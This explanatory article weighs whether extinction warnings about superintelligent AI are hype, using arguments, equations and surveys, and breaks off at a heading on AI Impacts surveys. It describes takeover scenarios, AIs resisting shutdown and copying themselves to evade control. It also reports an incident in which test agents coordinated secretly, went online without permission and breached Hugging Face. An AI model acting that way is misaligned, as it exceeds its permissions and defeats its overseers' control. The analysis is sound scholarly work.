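# Are warnings about superintelligent AI hype? What researchers and the public believe

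## What the dispute is about

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI systems cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The worry dates back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines than people can. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known book on the danger. The worry reached a wider public in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed AI as a risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and again in September 2026, when a departing researcher at the AI company Anthropic and a colleague who stayed both warned that the technology could kill everyone.

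Safety advocates are people who argue publicly that this risk exists and that it should change how companies build AI or how governments regulate it. Sceptics doubt that superintelligence is near, possible or dangerous in the way the advocates claim. They usually call the warnings "hype" or "hubris". Each word covers more than one accusation, and each accusation needs different evidence.

### The claim in three steps

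AI systems come to surpass people in ability. Their goals differ from ours. When the difference shows, we cannot stop them.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning for each step. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with a petition to halt the development of superintelligence, and he and his co-authors are largely unpersuaded by the objections they examine.) The case for machines surpassing people rests on Good's idea that an AI system that can do AI research can improve itself, the improved version is better at the next round, and ability may climb very fast.

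Two ideas support the claim about goals. One is that people are bad at specifying what they want, like King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. The other is that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged, so even a system with a harmless task has a reason to resist a shutdown. Bostrom adds the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal, so great intelligence would not by itself make a machine kind. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, an online summary of a philosophy paper, treats this thesis as one of the two premises of the argument for existential risk.

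None of this requires the machine to hate anyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions) would have to be conscious to be a threat. The writer Richard Seymour, in an essay summarised in Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), argues that a language model has no aims of its own and no will that lasts through time, and that talk of its "goals" only describes its behaviour. A safety advocate can reply that a system that acts as if it wanted to stay on is as hard to switch off as one that actually wants to.

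People who warn about superintelligence argue that it would anticipate our attempts to stop it because it would be far better than we are at planning and persuasion. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks the debate into chains of reasoning, identifies 12 speakers who argue that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity. Four speakers make the related argument that the gap in intelligence alone makes control impossible.

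Anyone who doubts the warnings has to reject at least one step in the argument for them. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) lists four ways the argument could fail. Scientific barriers may keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may prevent this by banning the research. Powerful systems may have goals that don't lead them to harm us, or we may reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do. People who agree that the danger is overblown can therefore disagree about why, and about what to do. Those who expect scientific barriers to hold need to do very little, while those who rely on oversight have to pay for a lot of it.

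AI could also surpass people through sheer numbers. Cappelen and colleagues describe a world in which millions of systems, each no more capable than a person, run much of the economy and the weapons and come into conflict with us. Some catastrophes don't depend on the three steps at all. A terrorist could use AI to design a pathogen even if the AI had no goals of its own, so someone can fear that outcome and still think talk of a machine takeover is nonsense.

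### AGI, superintelligence and P(doom)

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but nobody has agreed on a strict definition. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites both that definition and press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a different test, under which AGI arrives when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (2025)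 proposes that AGI should match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across ten areas of cognition. GPT-5 scored 57% on that scale.

A system could pass the profit test and fail the well-educated-adult test, or the reverse. So when a company announces that AGI is close, a critic who calls this hype may be disputing the system's abilities or only the label. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives an example from 2023, when researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. The same paper accuses DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic of fitting their working definitions to their own roadmaps.

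Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The threshold for this term also varies. The Future of Life Institute's petition, quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, defines it as a system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark gave CBS News a far more powerful example, a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion of us together. Some philosophers doubt that the idea is coherent, since intelligence may be a bundle of abilities that can't be ranked on a single scale. Bostrom responds by imagining a mind that thinks ordinary human thoughts, only vastly faster.

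P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The number means little unless the person also says which catastrophe, by when, and under what conditions. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Tegmark put the chance that we lose control in the next few decades "way above 50%", but only if a completely unfettered race to build superintelligent robots goes ahead. Cappelen and colleagues suggest at least 5% over a few thousand years. They count near-extinction and the loss of all meaningful choice as doom, but not a world in which AI governs and people still run their own lives. These three estimates cover different outcomes, periods and conditions, so they can't be ranked from calm to alarmed.

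Even with the question fixed, small disagreements grow. Let *s*₁ to *s*₄ be the chances that each of the four survival stories comes true, given that the earlier ones have failed. Then

P(doom) = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄)

If someone gives each survival story a 90% chance, the probability of doom is 0.01%. At 50% it is 6.25%, and at 10% it is about 66%. Even a small disagreement changes the result. A person who gives each story 60% gets about 2.6%, while one who gives each 40% gets about 13%. The method also assumes that the list of stories is complete, so it overstates the danger if humanity could survive in a way that is not listed.

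### What "hype" and "hubris" run together

The simplest objection is that the warnings exaggerate, because AI cannot do what they assume and will not be able to soon. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough. As his title indicates, he still thinks companies can cause harm by pursuing it.

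Another accusation is that the warnings help companies sell AI. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that companies with enormous valuations need to be selling enormously powerful products, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the human species. He thinks the warnings have this effect whether or not anyone intends it, and he allows that the risks may be real. Seymour's Jacobin essay, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), also makes the commercial accusation. Both describe "criti-hype", a word the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that feeds the excitement around its target.

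Seymour also holds that extinction talk draws attention away from the damage AI already does. This view, the distraction hypothesis, can be held without his other claims. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) expressly sets aside what the executives believe. She argues that their warnings, whatever their motive, are a convenient way to avoid the harms people can already see.

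Safety advocates are as ready as sceptics to accuse AI developers of hubris, or overestimating their own powers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project and takes superintelligence entirely seriously, says the companies cannot control even today's systems and are building smarter ones anyway. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) attacks the same confidence from the sceptics' side, arguing that technology "prophets" present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep us safe from it.

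The remaining charge is that forecasters overestimate how well they can predict the future. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objects to the assumption that the people who make the technology must know best where it leads. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to researchers who predict a date for the apocalypse and to those who predict there won't be one.

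None of these five charges implies another. An honest engineer with no shares may exaggerate what a model can do. An accurate warning may raise a company's share price or draw attention away from a more urgent warning. Someone who thinks AI is weak may worry very little about builders' control over it, while Kokotajlo worries about control because he thinks AI will be strong. The charges can still support one another as evidence. If a company profits from exaggerating, the profit is a plausible explanation for the exaggeration, but someone still has to show first that the company exaggerated.

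These charges also affect the three-step claim differently. The charge of exaggeration challenges the prediction that machines will surpass people, or at least its timing. The commercial and distraction charges concern the warning and its effects, so they don't challenge any of the steps. If builders overrate their control, the claim that we could not stop a powerful AI becomes stronger. If nobody can foresee much, confident alarm and confident dismissal are both less justified.

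### Who is arguing

Five groups recur in the evidence. Machine learning researchers in universities develop and study the methods behind modern AI, and most of them don't work on catastrophic risks. Staff of frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models, see those models first and often have a financial stake in them. AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced systems to their intended goals and under human control, and they work in frontier companies, universities and nonprofits. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms from existing systems, such as bias and surveillance, and prominent critics of extinction talk, including Timnit Gebru, come from this group. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have funded much AI safety research.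 One person can belong to several groups. Hubinger, for example, is both a company employee and a safety researcher, so a survey that assigns each person to one group would record only one of his roles.

### What evidence about opinion can answer

Surveys, interviews and press archives offer evidence about what people believe about the danger and how others treat those who speak about it in public. People's beliefs can differ from what their treatment of these speakers suggests. A researcher may privately put the risk at 10% and still roll her eyes at a colleague who says so on television. Researchers may also listen politely to a warning that hardly any of them accept.

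What researchers and the public believe does not settle whether the danger is real. Superintelligence does not exist, so no expert has a record of being right about it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most eminent people in the field, disagree so widely that at least one camp of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence on power-seeking AI in 2023, found it hard to be extremely confident either that the existential risk is large or that there is none. Still, if nearly everyone who understood these systems dismissed the risk, that would be a reason to doubt it, though a weaker one than a demonstrated flaw in the argument for it. How people receive the warnings is weaker evidence than expert opinion, since people have mocked both cranks and those who turned out to be right.

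Two kinds of error are common. Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. Suppose 1,000 researchers receive a questionnaire and 100 of them are worried about extinction. If 40% of the worried researchers reply and only 15% of the rest do, 40 of the 175 answers come from worried researchers, which is 23% when the true share is 10%. (The figures are invented, and the bias can run the other way if worried people are less likely to reply.) A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording of a question or message. For example, the same people may give different numbers when asked about "extinction" than when asked about "extremely bad outcomes".

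| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of researchers | How views spread across a defined group | Non-response bias; loose definitions of AGI and of catastrophe |
| Interviews | The reasons behind a view | Few people, and the interviewer chooses them |
| Open letters, resignations, reviews, public quarrels | How colleagues reacted at the time | Loud cases survive in the record; indifference leaves little trace |
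| Polls of the public | How common a worry is | Framing effects; many people answer without having thought about the question before |
| Experiments with the public | Whether a particular message changes answers | Often a single exposure, with the effect measured soon afterwards |
| Studies of the press and politics | Which risks get attention, and from whom | Coverage is a poor guide to belief, and trends that rise together may have separate causes |

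## The arguments that extinction warnings are hype or hubris

Some critics of the warnings argue that AI will not become powerful enough to threaten us, or not for a very long time, or that we could stop it if it did. Some critics also argue that the people who give the warnings benefit from them, or that listening to them harms the rest of us.

### Physical and practical limits

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that a machine would need more than intelligence to wipe us out. They note that species have driven others to extinction by competing with them for resources, hunting or over-consuming them, or changing the climate or habitat they relied on, and argue that AI can do none of these by itself. People supply its energy, chips and networks, so it does not compete with us for them. It cannot hunt us unless we give it weapons.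 Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres and power stations we build. The researchers conclude that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely and does not belong beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. They don't rule it out, and they want some research on it to continue.

The argument depends mostly on the point about resources. To do without people, a machine would need automated mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. According to the essay, until all that exists, a superintelligence would see that it needs us as we need oxygen-producing plants, and would try to preserve us.

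A machine that depended on people would have a reason to keep enough of us alive and working. People depend on wheat and cattle, and we preserve both without giving either any control. Dependence makes early extinction less likely, but it doesn't rule out a permanent loss of human control, which also counts as an existential catastrophe.

A machine might also get people to do the physical work for it. Swoboda and colleagues imagine a superintelligence that makes money on the financial markets, impersonates people and hacks into military networks. Richards and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that guessing at a superintelligence's tactics gives regulators nothing to act on. They recommend teaching people to spot manipulation and building software against it, as we already do with phishing. This is sensible advice about today's scams, but it is not evidence that the same defences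 would work against a far better persuader.

Their best example is the Late Devonian, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill off three-quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants. So, contrary to some warnings, the more intelligent species does not "naturally" eliminate the other. But the example also weakens their case, because the plants did this without wanting anything.

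The physical limits are a good reason to doubt that machines could replace us within a few years. How long those limits last depends on how fast people, or AI systems, automate the physical economy.

### Extrapolation and the intelligence explosion

Many forecasts of superintelligence take a rising line and extend it. The objection to this runs roughly as follows:

1. AI has improved quickly, but within frameworks that people designed and towards goals that people set.
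2. Superintelligence would need something else, a system that keeps improving itself without us and invents new concepts as it goes.
3. Success at the first kind of improvement is not evidence of the second.

The improvement so far therefore does not show that superintelligence is coming.

The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, defends this view by discussing three systems that improve themselves in some sense. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes. AlphaEvolve proposes better algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. He grants that such systems can improve parts of the machinery through which they learn, but he sees no sign of a self-sustaining process of improvement.

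Klainerman compares the problem to the origin of life. For seventy years scientists have tried to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemistry. They have produced many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another, and reactions that work alone may fail when another compound is present. He also asks what a training process would have to aim at in order to discover general relativity. Training pushes a system towards a target that somebody has specified, and nobody could have specified relativity before Einstein.

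*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for concern. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. As AI systems get better at AI research, they in effect enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems, and the cycle repeats. The paper focuses on software because a company can use a better program almost immediately, while better chips take years to make.

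This loop doesn't need a machine that could discover relativity. Cheaper ways to train and run models might be enough. The comparison with the origin of life is also weaker than it looks, because chemists are trying to start a process that nobody has started in a laboratory, while AI research is already under way. The question is how much of it can be done without people, and the two papers do disagree about that. Chan and colleagues' calculation assumes that AI does all the research, while Klainerman expects people to remain responsible, for the foreseeable future, for any major improvement that needs a new idea.

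OpenAI alone could run an automated workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers. It can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems do.

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easy ideas go first. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

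d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1, continues at a steady rate if it equals 1, and slows if it is below 1.

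Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's worth of work at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The estimates are very uncertain, by the paper's own account. In two of the three research areas, the 90% credible interval (the range with a 90% probability of containing the true value) extends below 1, and in one of them it extends down to 0.38. If λ were 0.8 and β were 1, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, and the ninth would take nearly 14 months. The data are therefore consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown.

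Those intervals don't account for every source of error. The data come from years when computing power was also growing fast, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from better hardware, which would make *r* look too high. If the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest models, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Training runs can take three months or more, and nobody has direct evidence on how much that would slow progress. Estimates of *r* could also be too low, for example because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

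Chan and colleagues themselves extrapolate, tentatively projecting that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. They extend a trend, measured by the research organisation METR, in how long a task AI systems can finish. That length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies it by about 11 and the faster one by 256, so the forecast depends heavily on which rate one uses.

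The extrapolation objection succeeds against anyone who says that an intelligence explosion is certain or already proven, but Chan and colleagues say only that one is possible and that the evidence is mixed. To dismiss that weaker claim, a sceptic would need evidence that *r* is below 1 or that some bottleneck will prevent an explosion, and an analogy with chemistry provides neither. Showing that an explosion would lead to extinction takes a separate argument, because the equation doesn't include an AI's goals or our ability to control it.

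### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI might change the world slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they are not calling AI weak. In a later guide to the essay, they wrote that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it.

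Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* describe four stages by which a technology spreads: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and habits and organisations adapt. He and Kapoor argue that both benefits and risks come mainly from use, which spreads slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They conclude that we will have time to adapt and can keep AI under control without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs".

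The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, quotes much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence to answer it. The pair studied about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A sepsis prediction tool sold by the company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

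The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The two sides partly count different things. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan counts as a user in studies like these, while her hospital, which has bought no such system, counts as a slow adopter in the other side's figures. Neither measure shows how many decisions AI changed.

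A more serious objection is that AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, without waiting for anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that their thesis would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because AI's effects come from deployment.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 makes that harder to maintain. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. No customer had adopted these agents. If an internal test counts as deployment, then deployment can happen before anyone outside the company has a say. Still, this was a security breach rather than a takeover, and the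 better auditing and monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might prevent another.

The two sides disagree less about how quickly AI would change the economy. Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman AI may not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) likewise notes that an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life. But slow economic change would not protect us from a system that caused serious harm before it left the laboratory.

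Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI will overtake people at everything that matters. They predict that it will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because chance limits what anyone can achieve. This matters for takeover stories, many of which rely on superhuman persuasion. The AI Futures Project accepts that there is a limit but sees no reason for it to be at the human level. In forecasting, the best amateurs beat professional pundits, and teams and weighted averages beat individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction can be tested now, unlike most claims in the dispute.

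Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining objection concerns how to treat a danger that may not exist. They call a risk "speculative" when we don't know whether it is zero but could find out. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative in this sense, but not nuclear war, because no observation will tell us whether a war is coming.

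The AI Futures Project doubts that the line is so clear. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for nuclear war before 2050 are below 16% and a quarter are above 40%. The project also notes that in early March 2020, some people thought a Covid pandemic was too speculative to prepare for because predictions of spread outside China still depended on unproven assumptions. It admits that other scares came to nothing. But if research can show whether a risk is zero, that is a reason to do the research before anyone builds the system.

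In a related complaint, Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. This is a good objection to someone who would act on any probability above zero, but it doesn't apply to someone like Hubinger, whose estimate is far from negligible.

### Checkpoints and human frailty

According to the Checkpoints for Intervention argument, even if a dangerous superintelligence is possible, people could prevent a catastrophe by intervening at several points. They decide whether to build such a system, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give up control of the resources the system needs, whether to give it access to weapons and whether to leave it switched on. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a short version of this argument: if you are worried about a malevolent, all-powerful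 computer, "don't build one".

Swoboda and colleagues see little hope that any checkpoint would work once superintelligence exists. Such a system could gain access to weapons by hacking. It could also copy itself to many places, or embed itself so deeply in power grids and financial networks that shutting it down would hurt us. Part of this argument is true by definition, because a superintelligence that greatly exceeds us at planning and persuasion will probably out-plan us. But the first dangerous systems may be only slightly better than people, or better at some things and worse at others, and switching those off might work.

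They take more seriously the possibility of stopping before anyone builds a superintelligence, but they doubt that we would recognise the danger and then agree to stop. New abilities have appeared in models without warning, developers understand little of how their systems work, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risk. A pause by one company also wouldn't stop the others, and when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. Klainerman notes that Anthropic's chief executive has since called for slower development of frontier models, but he says OpenAI kept racing.

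Safety advocates can accept much of this argument. Chan and colleagues propose more checkpoints, including outside evaluation before a company uses a system internally, limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and tests on networks cut off from the internet. To stop in time, somebody has to be looking for the danger, which is hard to arrange while telling everyone that it is hype.

The Argument from Human Frailty places the trouble in ourselves. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it:

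1. AI threatens our existence only in combination with human failings such as ignorance, recklessness and malice.
2. We can therefore reduce the threat by reducing those failings.
3. We have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. If so, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

The robotics researcher Noel Sharkey expressed the mood behind it when he blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype".

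The opening premise is hard to keep both true and useful. Several careful teams might each publish a harmless result, and the results might become dangerous in combination. If the teams' failure to coordinate counts as a human failing, then so does every technological accident, and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. To find out which failings matter most, we may have to study the takeover scenarios that we would neglect if we accepted the argument. We also can't rely on learning from our mistakes, as we do with most technologies, if the first big mistake is fatal.

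Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument contains an important truth, since ordinary carelessness and misuse are behind many serious AI risks, but that it does not justify neglecting the others. To defend the argument, its supporters would have to show that money spent on doomsday research would do more good elsewhere. That is possible, but pointing out that people are fallible does not establish it.

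### Distraction

According to the Distraction Argument, as reconstructed in the same paper, talk of extinction increases hype and investment. It also lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. The reasoning is that anything with all these effects distracts us from the harm AI is doing now, so talk of extinction does too.

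Swoboda and colleagues doubt almost every part of this argument. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the growth in funding and the worry about extinction. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Google searches on AI ethics had held steady or grown, as had funding for organisations in that field. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction may occur but judge the argument as a whole "largely unsupported".

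Their evidence is weaker than the verdict suggests, because it shows only that attention to present harms did not collapse. The critics can answer that this attention would have grown faster if nobody had been talking about extinction, and figures for total attention can't show whether they are right. Newsom's veto can't either, since legislators still spend time on a bill that fails. Experiments on what people worry about after reading extinction warnings come closer to testing the critics' claim.

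Richards and colleagues make a better version of the distraction argument because they name particular conflicts. Stopping companies from releasing models and datasets openly might help prevent an uncontrollable AI from spreading, but it would also make AI systems harder for outsiders to inspect and monopolies harder to break. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and researchers have only so much time. In these cases, addressing one worry can make it harder to address another. In other cases a single rule addresses both, such as the essay's proposal to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. So the argument holds for only some policies, and it is hard to tell which from a general claim that extinction talk is a distraction.

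### The marketing argument

The commercial accusation rests on the plausible premise that sounding dangerous makes a product sound powerful, which helps it sell. If that is right, AI companies gain when people believe the warnings. This gain would not prove that the warnings are insincere or false, though many critics conclude that they are.

Promises of superintelligence attract money. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* announces that GV, a venture capital firm, is co-leading a $650 million investment in a company that plans to build self-improving AI, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Foundation Capital's *Narrative power in the AI era*, also by an investor, argues that calling a new division the "Superintelligence Lab" helped Meta justify its spending and recruit researchers. But both examples involve promises about what AI will do, and neither shows that adding a warning of extinction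 brings in more money than the promises alone would, as the marketing argument requires.

Swoboda and colleagues give reasons to expect the opposite. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries typically played down the dangers of their products, and frightening people about AI is likely to bring more regulation. They also cite a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks.

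A critic can answer both points. Nobody buys a cigarette because it is deadly, but an army might well want an AI that could overpower other armies. And a company can advertise a spectacular future danger while hiding embarrassing defects in its current products.

A warning may be true even if it is pure salesmanship. To use invented figures, suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger existed, hearing it should leave your estimate at 10%. If the speaker knows the technology and is three times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't, your estimate should rise to 25%. The marketing argument can therefore justify ignoring what a company says, but not lowering your estimate below 10%.

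Several kinds of evidence would help to tell a sincere warning from a strategic one:

- **Cost.** A speaker who gives up a job, shares or sales has a weaker commercial motive. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. Support for regulation is harder to read, because a large company may gain from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.
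- **Private views.** Internal messages or testimony under oath may match what a company says in public, or contradict it.
- **Timing and audience.** A strategic speaker might warn investors just before a funding round and reassure regulators just before a vote. A sincere one should tell both roughly the same thing.
- **History.** Someone who held the view before having anything to sell did not adopt it to sell something, though money may have kept it alive.
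- **Agreement from outsiders.** If people with no stake in the companies reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, the companies' motives matter less.

The paper by Chan and colleagues does fairly well by these tests. Four of its 22 authors list an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. The paper asks governments to consider mandatory reporting, outside auditors inside AI companies and ways to pause particular research projects, all of which would constrain those companies. That is some evidence that the four mean what they say, though not that their companies would accept the rules.

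Klainerman finds it paradoxical that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 extinction statement while pursuing the technology so aggressively. They may have signed in bad faith, but someone who sincerely feared AI might also race to build it, believing that a less careful company would otherwise get there first. Their racing is therefore weak evidence about whether they were sincere. Klainerman also considers publicity, OpenAI's valuation and its claim to be approaching superintelligence as possible motives for the company's release of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, but says that "we do not know" which, if any, applied.

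Critics of the warnings have motives too. Nick Clegg was a senior executive at Meta when he dismissed futuristic predictions about AI, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, works at Google. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens says she thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true. But a motive doesn't make a claim false, whether the claim comes from an executive at Meta or at Anthropic.

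### Hubris in both directions

Klainerman thinks AI companies overrate what they can build. If he is right, they are wasting a great deal of money on a fantasy, and a machine takeover is not much of a danger. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries about a different kind of arrogance. He writes in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) that it would be "an act of hubris or insanity" to think the technology is without risk.

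Clark still wants to build it because he believes it could help with humanity's greatest problems. His candour shows that he doesn't think AI is safe, but it doesn't show that Anthropic can manage the risk he describes. A critic can reasonably say that going ahead after such a warning is more serious hubris than thinking AI is safe.

Critics also accuse forecasters of hype or hubris. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) mock those who write "speculative non-fiction" about AGI, with sweeping visions of how it will transform society, the economy and politics. Narayanan and Kapoor object to numerical estimates of AI risk. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but estimates of AI risk rest on neither past cases nor a precise model, and they often differ by orders of magnitude.

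Sceptics can overrate their foresight too. Richards and colleagues write that the unknowns grow exponentially as we look further ahead, which makes it impractical to plan around distant forecasts. They also call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. If the future is that hard to predict, they can't be so sure that it is safe. They could reply that the burden of proof is on whoever predicts something extraordinary, which is a sensible rule in most arguments. The AI Futures Project objects that, under this rule, enough uncertainty about everything would lead us to act as if we were certain of safety.

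The argument in the 2023 Noema essay also depended on people noticing each checkpoint and intervening in time. Three years later, Agüera y Arcas told Axios that AI is moving faster than democratic government, the economy and the law were designed to handle. He was not talking about extinction and did not take back what he had written, but those are the institutions that would have to intervene.

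## Surveys that ask researchers for dates and probabilities

In September 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review called *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. His evidence was a poll of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which gives that title to distinguished researchers. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked them when we would achieve it. Of the 193 fellows, 80 answered. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never happen.

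Etzioni wanted to correct the impression left by a survey that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people and 170 replied. The typical respondent saw a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and the group saw about a one-in-three chance that it would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. Etzioni objected that many of these people came from conferences on AGI or on the philosophy of AI. His objection is fair, since people who attend a conference on AGI probably already take the idea seriously.

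Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. A fellow who chose "more than 25 years" might or might not have been worried about it. Another survey from the same year supports their point. Researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061, a date well within Etzioni's "more than 25 years" category. Their median estimate of the chance that such machines would have an "extremely bad" effect, such as human extinction, was still 5%.

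### The AI Impacts surveys

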